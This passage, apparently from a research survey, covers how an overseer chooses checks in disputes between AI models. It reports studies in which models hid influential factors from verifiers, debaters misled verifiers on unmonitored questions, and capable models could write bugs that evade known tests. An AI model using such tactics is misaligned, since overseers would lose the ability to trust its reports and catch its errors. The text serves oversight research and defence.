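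The percentages are shares of all factors. The 36.9% appears to include every factor that had any influence, since the remaining 63.1% matches the share that the agent exaggerated once exaggerating earned a bonus. Some of this hiding may have brought no benefit, because when a factor always changes the answer, the checks have no noise, so an honest rating and a rating of zero can score equally well.

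A verifier can keep most of the advantage of targeting by adding a report-independent floor, a share of the checking budget that it spends without regard to what the model says. With k checks, m factors and a floor share α, the expected number of checks on a factor is

α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × (its rating / the sum of all ratings).

With one check, five factors and a 10% floor, every factor has at least a 2% chance of being checked. In the simulation, this floor raised truthful ratings to about 98%. Two other scoring methods that reward honesty when the checks are fixed gave the same result, so the problem comes more from how the checks are chosen than from the scoring formula.

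A 10% floor won't always be enough. Suppose two of five factors each change the answer half the time and the other three never do. The paper's formula then requires a floor above 45% for honesty to beat hiding everything. If each check used 30 changes instead of three, a floor of 8% would be enough. A 10% floor was probably enough in the simulation because most factors either always or never changed the answer.

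The theorem about the floor also compares honesty only with rating every factor at zero. In the simulations, honesty beat every partial distortion the researchers tried once the floor reached 10%, but small distortions can lower a model's expected loss in other cases. In the example with five factors, one check and a 50% floor, an honest model has an expected loss of 0.058. Rating one irrelevant factor at 0.1 instead of 0 lowers its expected loss to 0.056, because the false rating draws some checks away from the factors with noisy results.

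Zhang and colleagues then tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models on questions about social bias, mathematics, reading and common sense. Each model chose from a menu of possible reports, each shown with its expected reward. The models nearly always hid everything when checks followed the ratings, and nearly always chose the honest report when checks didn't. The prompt told them to pick the highest reward shown, so this mostly shows that they could find the largest number in a list. When the prompt only described the checking rule, they chose the honest report much less often.

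In games with repeated rounds and feedback, checking in proportion to the ratings led to more hiding, and the effect was clearer in the two strongest models. So current models seem to respond only weakly to this incentive unless someone explains it to them. Training on such a score could teach a model to hide factors even if it never works out why hiding improves its score, but the researchers did not train any models.

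A floor can also catch misleading reports that aren't strategic. In one test question, Helen did badly on the mathematics part of an interview and John did well. Asked who was good at mathematics, the model answered John. Changing the genders changed its answer, but the model had rated gender at zero. A verifier that checked only in proportion to the ratings would never have checked gender.

### What random checks cost

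When nobody is gaming the rule, random checks are less informative on average than well-targeted ones. In the patch dispute at even odds, an overseer that picks one of the three checks at random gains 0.22 bits on average, compared with 0.53 from the full test run. If it picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise runs the tests, it gains 0.50 bits, so a little randomness loses little information. Relying entirely on random checks can require much more checking. On Bui and Mai's multiple-choice questions, it needed more than twice as many verified answers as the targeted rule.

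A small floor also gives little protection in a long argument. One random check on an argument of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of finding a single false step. Under the audit rule at the start of this section, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 times the debater's gain from the lie. An opponent that knows where the error is can point to it, so a floor is more useful when the opponent might miss the error or when there are only a few claims to check.

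The overseer doesn't have to spread the floor evenly across factors. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to factors that are known to be critical for safety or that models have under-reported. Models still have an incentive to be honest as long as the overseer sets the weights before it reads the report and gives every factor some chance of being checked.

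## How many checks a dispute needs: results from active learning and sequential testing

The four ways of choosing checks lead to different advice largely because they depend on four questions: how many checks a dispute needs, whether the overseer's probabilities can be trusted, whether debaters who know the selection rule can exploit it, and what happens when neither model can locate a flaw. Two older fields have worked on the first question. Active learning studies which examples a learner should have an expert label, and sequential testing studies when someone collecting evidence should stop. Neither field was developed for disputes between models, so their results apply only where their assumptions hold.

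### Halving the candidates

Suppose exactly one of N possible answers is right and every check returns a correct yes or no. If the overseer can always choose a check that splits the remaining answers evenly, it needs about log₂ N checks, which is 10 for 1,024 answers and 20 for a million. If the answers are equally likely, no method can do better on average, because a yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information.

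Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, gives the example of m points on a line, labelled 0 to the left of an unknown cut-off and 1 everywhere else. Labelling the middle point shows which half contains the cut-off, and repeating this determines every label after about log₂ m steps. The same search can find the first point at which two computations diverge, as in *Verde*.

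Sometimes no check splits the candidates well. Dasgupta's example is m points on a circle, where a straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones. If the line cuts off at most one positive point, each negative label rules out only one possibility, and the learner may have to label all m points. An argument that relies on 1,000 citations, at most one of them false, is just as hard to check, because finding one citation accurate doesn't show whether the others are.

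Such cases are not always typical. If every way of dividing the circle is equally likely, the average number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of m. Most lines cut off a large block of points, so a few widely spaced labels will include a point in the block, and repeated halving then finds its two ends. But Dasgupta constructs other problems in which even the average is at least m/8. The overseer can therefore find a widespread flaw by itself with few checks, but it may need very many to find an isolated one unless an opponent can point to it, which is an assumption behind the results on debate query complexity.

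### Splitting as evenly as possible

When no perfect split exists, the overseer can still pick the check that comes closest to dividing the remaining probability in half. With perfect yes-or-no checks, this is the same as picking the check with the highest expected information gain. Dasgupta proved that this greedy rule needs on average at most

4 × ln(1/p)

times as many checks as the best possible plan, where p is the prior of the least likely candidate. For 1,000 equally likely candidates, that is about 28 times as many. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a tighter bound of ln(1/p) + 1, or about eight times. They also note that guaranteeing a much better ratio is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to do so.

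These figures are upper limits, and greedy splitting often does much better, but it can do very badly when some candidates are extremely unlikely. Dasgupta describes a family of problems with 2n + 1 candidates in which the best plan needs fewer than three checks on average and the greedy rule needs at least n/2.

Halving adds nothing when the overseer has a perfect check and only has to choose between two answers, since one check is enough. It helps when the overseer must search for something inside the dispute, such as the location of a bug. Even then, the overseer needs error-free checks and a list of candidates that includes the true one. Such a list can be made from the files in a software project, but usually not from possible reasons why a research conclusion might be wrong.

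### When checks only help together

Each side in a dispute can be right for many reasons. If the patch has a bug, the bug could be in any of hundreds of places, and the overseer can reject the patch without knowing which. In one of Golovin and colleagues' examples, there are n equally likely explanations, and all but one support the same verdict. Each check tests whether one particular explanation is true. Checking the exception settles the verdict immediately. But every check separates just one explanation from the rest, so an overseer that chooses checks by how evenly they split the explanations has no reason to start with the exception and may need about n/2 checks on average.

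Scoring checks by what they reveal about the verdict solves that problem but fails on another that Golovin and colleagues found. In a concrete version, a bug is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 files, and the overseer needs to know which file to send back. A log contains ten yes-or-no flags that together give the file's number, but there is a 50% chance that the logging system swapped yes and no in every flag. The overseer can look up whether the flags were swapped, read one flag, or open one file to see if the bug is there.

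The best plan is to look up whether the flags are reversed and then read all ten, which takes 11 checks. But the look-up alone gives no information about which file has the bug, and neither does a single flag, because it might be reversed. All 11 checks therefore start with zero information gain and zero value. Opening a file has a gain of about 0.01 bits, since it might be the right one. An overseer that looks only one check ahead, by either measure, will therefore open files one at a time and need about 512 checks on average. In general, the greedy rules can need more checks than the best plan by a factor that grows like n/log n, where n is the number of explanations.

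Looking two checks ahead would be enough in this example, because the look-up and one flag together halve the list. It would fail if three checks were useful only in combination. Golovin and colleagues propose a different score, in a method called EC²:

1. List every pair of explanations that would lead to different verdicts.
2. Weight each pair by the product of the two explanations' probabilities.
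3. Run the check that should eliminate the most weight for its cost, counting a pair as eliminated when the result rules out at least one of its two explanations.

In the file example, each file has two explanations, one with normal flags and one with reversed flags. Looking up whether the flags are reversed rules out half of the 2,048 explanations, which eliminates 75% of the pairs. Reading a flag also eliminates 75%, while opening a file eliminates only about 0.3% on average, so EC² finds the plan with 11 checks. The expected cost of an EC² plan is never more than 2 × ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best plan, where p is now the probability of the least likely explanation.

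The guarantee also covers noisy checks, even when their errors are correlated. The overseer treats each combination of a true answer and a pattern of errors as a separate explanation, then aims for the verdict it would reach after running every available check. Some chance of error may remain even then, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) also notes. In the patch dispute at even odds, the code reading could never overturn the test run, so the overseer would only need to run the tests and would still be wrong 10% of the time.

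Golovin and colleagues also tested a fast approximation of EC² on identifying which of four economic theories best described how a person chose between lotteries. With 1,000 simulated people whose behaviour followed known parameters, the approximation identified the right theory significantly more accurately than information gain, and information gain beat random questions. One-step value of information did significantly worse than random questions. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation. So information gain can work well in practice despite its poor worst case, although these results come from one kind of problem.

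### Knowing when to stop

When a check can be wrong, the overseer may need to repeat it. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed a method for deciding when to stop. The overseer updates the odds between two hypotheses after each result and stops once the odds pass a limit in either direction. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, according to *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012).

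Suppose the overseer in the patch dispute starts at even odds and wants a verdict with at most a 5% chance of error, which requires odds of at least 19 to 1. A test run is right 90% of the time, so each result multiplies the odds in favour of the model it supports by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Once one model leads by two results, the odds are 81 to 1 and the overseer stops. A code reading multiplies the odds by only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the overseer needs a lead of four readings, which gives odds of about 30 to 1.

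If each check is right with probability q and the overseer stops at a lead of k, the average number of checks is

k/(2q − 1) × (odds − 1)/(odds + 1),

where the odds are (q/(1 − q))ᵏ. The table compares this with fixing the number of checks in advance and following the majority.

| Plan | Average number of checks | Average cost | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs until one model leads by two | 2.4 | 9.8 | 1.2% |
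| Three test runs | 3 | 12 | 2.8% |
| Code readings until one model leads by four | 9.3 | 9.3 | 3.3% |
| Fifteen code readings | 15 | 15 | 5.0% |

Stopping early saves effort because most disputes are easy to resolve. The first two test runs agree 82% of the time, and the overseer runs more checks only when they conflict.

A 5% target may still be too strict. Running the test once gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time and takes four units. Continuing until one side leads by two takes another 5.8 units on average and lowers the chance of error by 8.8 percentage points. The extra runs are worthwhile only if a wrong verdict would lose more than about 66 units. Wald's test can reach an error target with few runs, but the overseer still has to choose the target.

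All these figures assume that repeated checks err independently, given which model is right. Running the same test suite twice on the same code usually returns the same result, so the "2.4 test runs" would have to come from different suites that miss different bugs. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, notes that in problems such as medical diagnosis, repeating a test is useless except to correct for experimental error.

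Ignoring shared errors can make the overseer far too confident. Suppose one patch in ten misleads every reader, and readers are right 78% of the time on the others. A single reading is still right 70% of the time overall, so the overseer might continue to treat errors as independent. It would stop once one answer led by four readings, expecting to be wrong 3.3% of the time, but it would actually be wrong 10.6% of the time. More readings could not bring that below 10%. Reviewers that share training data may make shared errors like these.

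### Sequential testing for a model that judges debates

Independence is easier to arrange when an auditor can draw its own test questions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, applied sequential testing to verifiers, which are models trained on debate transcripts to become better judges. They tested whether this training could make verifiers worse at related questions that nobody was monitoring. In some debates, one debater argued for the right answer to the monitored question but framed the evidence to mislead the verifier about something else. For example, a debate about whether some code works could leave the verifier with a false belief about whether it is secure.

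Their audit rephrases an unmonitored question in many ways and compares the verifier's confidence in the right answer before and after training. If its confidence falls too far on any phrasing, the audit reports a failure. If an initial search finds no failure, the auditor draws new phrasings at random from a fixed generator. After t of these with no failure, it can say with 95% confidence that at least a share

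0.05^(1/t)

of the generator's phrasings are free of this problem. It takes 59 phrasings without a failure to show that the share is at least 95%, and 299 to show that it is at least 99%. The auditor can look at the result after every phrasing and stop whenever it likes without weakening the guarantee.

The verifiers tested had 8 to 20 billion parameters. Those trained on the misleading transcripts could be more accurate on the unmonitored questions than those trained on honest ones, yet the audit found more failures in them when it varied the wording. Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. The guarantee covers phrasings from the generators the auditor used, or from ones known to be similar, but not arguments that a debater writes specifically to mislead the verifier.

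### Choosing the check that separates the leader from its rivals

Wald's test repeats one kind of check. Herman Chernoff extended it to cases where the experimenter can choose a different check each time, in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted in 1992). His rule starts from the answer that currently fits the evidence best. For each check, it asks how much evidence a result would add on average against a rival, supposing that the leading answer is right:

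evidence = the average of log₂ [P(result given leader) / P(result given rival)].

The overseer measures how well each check separates the leader from each rival, and uses the lowest of these values as the check's score. It then runs the check with the highest score. If some checks take more resources than others, it first divides each score by the resources the check takes.

This differs from information gain, which averages over the possibility that either model is right and shrinks as the overseer becomes more confident. The difference matters when a check is better at confirming one answer than the other. Suppose a static analyser takes one unit, catches one bug in four, and raises a false alarm on one safe patch in 100.

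| Check | Cost | Evidence per unit of cost if "safe" leads | Evidence per unit of cost if "bug" leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test run | 4 | 0.63 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Short code reading | 1 | 0.49 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Static analyser | 1 | 0.35 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Background claim | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under Chernoff's rule, the overseer should run tests while it thinks "safe" is more likely and use analysers while it thinks "bug" is more likely, because an analyser's alarm would be strong evidence of a bug. As before, the errors in repeated results must be independent, so the overseer would need several different analysers.

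With more than two answers, the rule can call for a random mixture of checks. If one check separates the leader only from rival X, and another separates it only from rival Y, each scores zero on its own. Tossing a coin each time to choose between them builds up evidence against both rivals. The randomness here is unrelated to keeping debaters honest, and alternating between the two checks would work just as well.

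*Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) describes Chernoff's rule as optimal in the limit as the allowed chance of error approaches zero. An overseer with only a handful of checks is far from that limit. In the patch dispute, the rule selects test runs over code readings, but at a 5% error target, code readings take slightly fewer units (9.3, compared with 9.8 for test runs). Test runs take fewer units only at stricter targets. At a 0.1% target, they take 20 units on average, and code readings take 22.5.

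Early on, Chernoff's rule can also focus on the wrong rival because it gives a guess based on two results the same weight as one based on 200. *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) compared it with a rule that approximates information gain. Chernoff's 1973 survey reports that the information rule did better in both test problems, which were finding the odd coin in a group and working out which of three populations had which average, in simulations with an error rate of about 5%. Chernoff also writes that choosing each check by how much it alone is expected to reduce entropy is generally not optimal in the long run. So information gain may be the better guide for the first few checks, and Chernoff's rule for a long investigation with a very low error target.

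When a dispute has only two possible answers, varying the checks may bring little benefit. Nitinawarat and colleagues prove that if the number of checks is large and fixed in advance, repeating the single most discriminating check lowers the chance of error as fast as any adaptive plan. With three possible answers, adapting can help. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) also finds that adapting gains little when one check is the most informative whatever the prior. An overseer that can repeat one clearly best check can therefore gain more from stopping at the right time than from an elaborate rule for choosing checks.

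### Learning from many disputes

An overseer that handles hundreds of disputes could use the results to learn a general rule, such as one that predicts which patches have bugs. A simple form of active learning starts with a set of candidate rules, asks for a label only when the remaining candidates disagree, and discards the rules that the label contradicts. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, analyses how many labels this takes using the disagreement coefficient:

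θ = the largest value of (share of cases on which rules within distance r of the best rule disagree) / r.

The distance between two rules is the share of cases on which they give different answers, and r can be any positive distance. If θ is small, the set of cases that still need labels shrinks quickly as the learner rules out bad candidates.

Suppose the right rule flags every patch above a certain length. Rules that differ from it on at most 1% of patches have slightly higher or lower cut-offs. Together they disagree on 2% of patches, so θ is 2. Now suppose the right rule flags only patches within a narrow range of lengths that covers 1% of patches. A rule that flags a tiny range somewhere else differs from it on just over 1% of patches, but such rules together disagree about every patch, so θ is 100.

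If one candidate rule is perfect and the labels are always right, the share of cases in dispute halves after a number of labels roughly proportional to θ × d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. Halving the allowed error rate therefore adds one more batch of labels, whereas it would roughly double the total if the cases to label were chosen at random.

This is similar to Bui and Mai's finding that most of the savings came from skipping questions on which all the models agreed. But a learner that skips these questions never finds the errors that all its candidates share, and such errors were common in the VeriHarness data.

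Noise that no candidate rule can explain limits the savings much more severely. Let η be the error rate of the best available rule and ε the extra error that the learner will accept. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, prove that in the hardest cases, a learner that chooses its labels needs a number at least proportional to

d × η²/ε².

When the examples to label are chosen at random, the corresponding number of labels is d × η/ε². Choosing which examples to label can therefore reduce the number by a factor of at most about 1/η, ignoring constants, or ten if the best rule is wrong 10% of the time. This factor doesn't depend on how accurate the learner needs to be, and halving ε quadruples the number of labels for both methods.

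The limit comes from cases where a label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With η at 10% and ε at 1%, the hard cases in the proof have labels that are right about 58% of the time. A learner that chooses well can go straight to these cases, but it still needs many labels for each kind of case to see which answer is more common. Human judgements about whether a study is well designed may be this noisy, and the same square law is why one debate protocol could need 20 million ratings to settle a single challenge. Hanneke shows that active learning can do better with milder noise, when every rule nearly as accurate as the best one gives nearly the same answers.

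These results assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed pair of models working on one kind of task, but becomes doubtful once the models are trained on the overseer's verdicts, because their mistakes will then change.

### Estimating how often a model is wrong

If an overseer sets its priors about a model's reliability from its past checks, it will overestimate the model's error rate if it checked suspicious claims more often than others. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims. Another model disputes 200 of them, of which 40% are wrong, and accepts the other 800, of which 5% are wrong. The first model's true error rate is 12%. If the overseer checks 100 disputed claims and 20 accepted ones, it should find about 41 errors in 120 checks, which would suggest an error rate of 34%.

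The overseer can correct this bias if it chose claims at random with known probabilities. It gives each checked claim an importance weight of 1/p, where p was the chance of checking it. Each disputed claim had a 1 in 2 chance, so it counts as two claims. Each agreed claim had a 1 in 40 chance, so it counts as 40. The estimate is then

(40 × 2 + 1 × 40) / 1,000 = 12%.

As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains, the correction is exact on average because the learner sets the selection probabilities, so the bias in its sample is known. Beygelzimer and colleagues use these weights to train classifiers. In one test with handwritten digits, their method did about as well as a learner trained on every label, while using fewer than a third of the labels. On five other datasets, a simpler version used between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rates ranged from about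 three percentage points lower to slightly higher.

Large weights make an estimate unstable. If the overseer happens to find no errors among the 20 agreed claims, its estimate falls to 8%, and if it finds two, the estimate rises to 16%. The estimate's standard error is 3.9 percentage points. Choosing all 120 claims at random would lower this to 2.8 points, and checking about 43 disputed claims and 77 agreed ones would lower it to 2.3. Finding the most errors and best measuring a model's error rate therefore require different checks. *Active Testing* (2021) develops ways to choose which examples to label specifically for measurement, and reports much more precise estimates from fewer labels.

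Weighting cannot correct for claims that have no chance of being checked. Beygelzimer and colleagues' basic guarantee requires every case to have a minimum probability of being selected. A minimum that does not depend on what debaters report also discourages them from hiding claims. One minimum can serve both purposes if the overseer records the probability of each check.

In cross-examination, model B chooses which of model A's steps the overseer checks. Nobody knows how likely B was to choose each step, so the overseer can't calculate the weights. It can still use the result to settle that dispute, but it needs a separate random sample to estimate how often A is wrong.

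## Whether the overseer's probabilities can be trusted

To calculate information gain or value of information, the overseer must know how likely each result would be if A were right and if B were right. In the patch dispute so far, the overseer has known these probabilities. Suppose instead that it believes a full test run points to the right model 90% of the time, but the true figure is 60%, perhaps because the tests cover little of the code that the patch changes.

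When the overseer considers both models equally likely to be right, it expects 0.53 bits of information from the test run but gets 0.03. A code reading would have provided 0.12 bits at a quarter of the cost. After the test, the overseer reports 90% confidence in a verdict that is right 60% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, this is 0.42 bits worse on average than skipping the test and reporting 50%. If the overseer ran more independent tests until one model led by two results, its confidence would rise to 98.8%, but it would be right only 69% of the time.

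The same mistake can make a check harmful. Suppose the overseer gives the patch a 90% prior probability of being safe, and the loss is 100 for accepting a buggy patch and 20 for rejecting a safe one. The overseer expects running the tests to lower its expected loss from 10 to 2.8. If the tests are actually 60% reliable, it accepts a buggy patch 4% of the time and rejects a safe one 36% of the time, so its expected loss rises to 11.2, before counting the resources the run uses. A check is guaranteed not to increase expected loss only if the overseer knows how far to trust the result. An overseer that knew the true reliability would accept the patch whatever the tests showed, so its expected loss would stay at 10.

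Over many disputes, the overseer might notice that its tests are less reliable than it assumed. Two independent test runs agree 82% of the time if each is 90% reliable, but only 52% of the time if each is 60% reliable. Frequent agreement is weaker evidence that the tests are reliable, because two test suites that miss the same bugs also agree.

### Robust versions of information gain

One response is to choose checks that would still be informative if the assumed probabilities were somewhat wrong. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, do this for errors in the prior. They consider every prior within a distance ε of the assumed one, which they call the ambiguity set, and look for the lowest information gain that any of these priors would give. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the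 average of log(new probability / assumed probability) under the new distribution. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they use a close approximation:

robust gain = the largest value, over λ > 0, of −λε − λ ln(average of exp(−D/λ)).

For each possible answer, D is the average information the check would provide if that answer were true. The average over answers is weighted by the assumed prior, and the exponential gives extra weight to the answers under which the check would reveal least.

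In their example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of some condition and can order one of two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. Both tests have an expected information gain of 0.31 bits. If the true prior is 40%, A's gain falls to 0.28 bits and B's only to 0.30, so a cautious doctor would choose B.

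This method wouldn't help in the patch dispute. Each of the three checks is equally informative whichever model is right, so D is the same for both answers and the formula returns the ordinary gain for any ε. Go and Isaac also treat the reliability of each check as certain, but the overseer is wrong about that reliability.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, allow for both kinds of error. They treat the choice of check as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The experimenter chooses a rule for picking checks, which may be random. Nature sees the rule, but not which check it will pick, and changes the joint probabilities of answers and results to make the checks as uninformative as possible. Without a limit, nature could make every result independent of the answer, and every gain would be zero. The researchers therefore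 give nature a budget, ρ, for the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed probabilities. A check's robust gain is then

α/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ [average of P(result given answer)^α]^(1/α),

where the sum runs over the possible results and the average over the possible answers. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger budget means a smaller α. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary expected information gain. When α is close to 1, the robust gain is roughly the ordinary gain minus a penalty for checks whose informativeness varies a lot from one outcome to another.

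The overseer also updates its beliefs more cautiously, by raising each likelihood to the power α. When α is 0.5, a result that would have multiplied the odds by 9 multiplies them by only 3, so an overseer that started at 50% ends up at 75% instead of 90%.

The two methods can recommend different checks. With α at 0.5, the 2026 formula gives blood test A 0.23 bits and test B 0.17, so the doctor should choose A. Test A scores higher because nature can shift probabilities but can't produce an outcome the doctor considers practically impossible, such as test A missing the condition. The method therefore offers little protection against a false claim that a check never makes a certain kind of error.

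In one of Abdulsamad and colleagues' simulations, an experimenter divides 100 people between two groups to estimate a success rate for each. The results vary more than the experimenter assumes. The error in the table is the root mean squared error of the estimates.

| α | People in the first group | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary information gain) | 41 | 0.106 |
| 0.527 | 33 | 0.091 |
| 0.278 | 18 | 0.075 |
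| 0.147 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.041 | 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.011 | 0 | 0.120 |

Moderate caution reduced the error by a third and completely changed the design, but extreme caution was worse than none. In a second simulation, which fitted a straight line to noisy data, choosing good measurements mattered more than caution. With ordinary updating, replacing random measurements with the most informative ones cut the error from 0.68 to 0.257, and the most cautious setting lowered it only to 0.247. Caution helped more when the measurements were random, lowering the error from 0.68 to 0.46.

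The experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data, and Abdulsamad and colleagues call this choice subjective. Harikumar and colleagues face the same problem in a method that picks the decision with the best worst-case outcome. For example, it might pick a treatment that would still work if a patient's cholesterol differed somewhat from the recorded value. They show that underestimating the possible variation makes decisions look safer than they are.

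A single budget for all checks wouldn't correct the overseer's mistake in the patch dispute either. The budget must be 0.45 bits to allow for a test run that is 60% reliable instead of 90%. In the worst case within that budget, the gain from the test run falls to 0.03 bits, which is the true figure. But a budget of only 0.13 bits is enough to reduce the worst-case gain from the code reading to zero. The overseer would still choose the test run, because the shared budget would make it discount both checks when it had overestimated only the test run.

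### Why a debater is a worse opponent than nature

The robust formula is useful because nature's budget is limited, but a debater has no such limit. A test suite that catches 90% of ordinary bugs may catch none of the bugs that a capable model writes with that suite in mind. On such a patch, the tests would favor the wrong model every time. Allowing for this would take a budget of 3.3 bits, but 0.74 bits is already enough to make the test run worthless, so an overseer that prepared for this worst case would have no reason to run the tests.

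A debater may also know more than nature does in these games. Nature acts without knowing which check the rule will pick, but a debater in a dispute with several rounds can see each result and adapt its next argument. Training can make this worse if the overseer's verdicts determine the reward, because it then favours arguments the overseer misjudges, even if no model sets out to find them. A debater might also deliberately distort the overseer's beliefs about its checks.

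Harikumar and colleagues say they use an adversary as a technical way to get worst-case guarantees, and don't necessarily assume that a real one exists in scientific work. That makes sense for measurement error, which doesn't respond to the experimenter's plans. A debater might respond to the overseer's plans, so the overseer is safer with rules whose guarantees don't depend on its probabilities, such as Bui and Mai's stopping rule, or with checks that the debater can't influence.

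### Errors that models share

An overseer can also misjudge how much it learns when models agree. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong 1.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, it is wrong 5.2% of the time.

Correlations of this size are common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average of 0.39 between pairs in a panel of nine AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

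k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

which gives 2.18 for this panel. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

Other tasks show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so an overseer with a good way to check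 answers could have done much better than the vote.

The overseer may share these errors too if it is a model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduced a similarity measure for this problem:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Chance agreement depends on accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors will still agree on at least 81% of questions. The measure removes this effect and counts two wrong answers as agreement only to the extent that the models favour the same wrong option.

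In one study, nine models judged free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a dispute, an overseer with this bias would tend to favour the debater that makes the same mistakes as it does.

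Choosing models from different developers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Gorbett and colleagues found a real difference between model families, but it had little practical effect. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models matters at least as much as how different they are.

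### When disagreement reveals an error

Gorbett and Jana's signal, a second model's surprise at the first model's answer, works best when only the first model is wrong. When a Qwen model read an OLMo model's answers to MMLU questions, the signal had an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty had 0.50, no better than guessing. The two models were the same size. But when the same Qwen model read a Mistral model's answers to trivia questions, the signal had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty had 0.85. Qwen and Mistral were almost equally accurate on those questions, and Gorbett and Jana think they probably had similar gaps in their knowledge.

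The next table compares three ways of using the second model. It gives average AUROC for pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

| Questions | Surprise at the answer | Asking whether the answer is right | Answering independently and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Trivia, with a source text | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Trivia, no source text | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
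| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Surprise gives the most accuracy for the computation it uses, but it is weak on mathematics, where an error may lie in one step of a long solution. Having the second model solve the problem itself works much better there, though it takes more computation. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the numbers may differ for current models.

A rule that checks only disputed claims never examines the errors that both models share, however good the signal is. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement revealed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors. An overseer that settled every dispute perfectly, with no limit on checks, would still miss about three fifths of those errors. Its records would contain only disputed claims, so they couldn't reveal the errors it had missed. The same problem appeared in VeriHarness, where 34%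 of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution that requires no verified answers. The overseer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that pairs of models both accepted in their written answers were false. Using this method, the overseer could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that looks the same as agreement on the truth.

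The researchers trained a detector on the models' activations to find individual errors. Of the 10% of jointly accepted claims it rated most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On unfamiliar datasets, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65. An overseer could use such a detector to choose some of the jointly accepted claims to check, but it would still need to check a random sample to estimate how many errors the detector misses.

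### How well calibrated overseers are

An overseer is well calibrated if the verdicts it gives 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. AI judges often aren't. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a model compare 490 pairs of answers and state the probability that the first was better. Its stated probabilities above 80% averaged 88%, but the first answer was better in 76% of those cases. Probabilities taken directly from the model's output were worse calibrated. Those above 80% averaged 98%, but the first answer was better in 61% of cases. This is close to the patch example, where 90% confidence goes with 60% accuracy.

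For some models, these output probabilities are misleading. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that three Qwen3.5 judges tended to be more confident when wrong, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49. The paper's method instead estimates confidence from the judge's written reasoning, for example by checking whether the individual steps support the verdict, and raised the range to 0.56–0.70.

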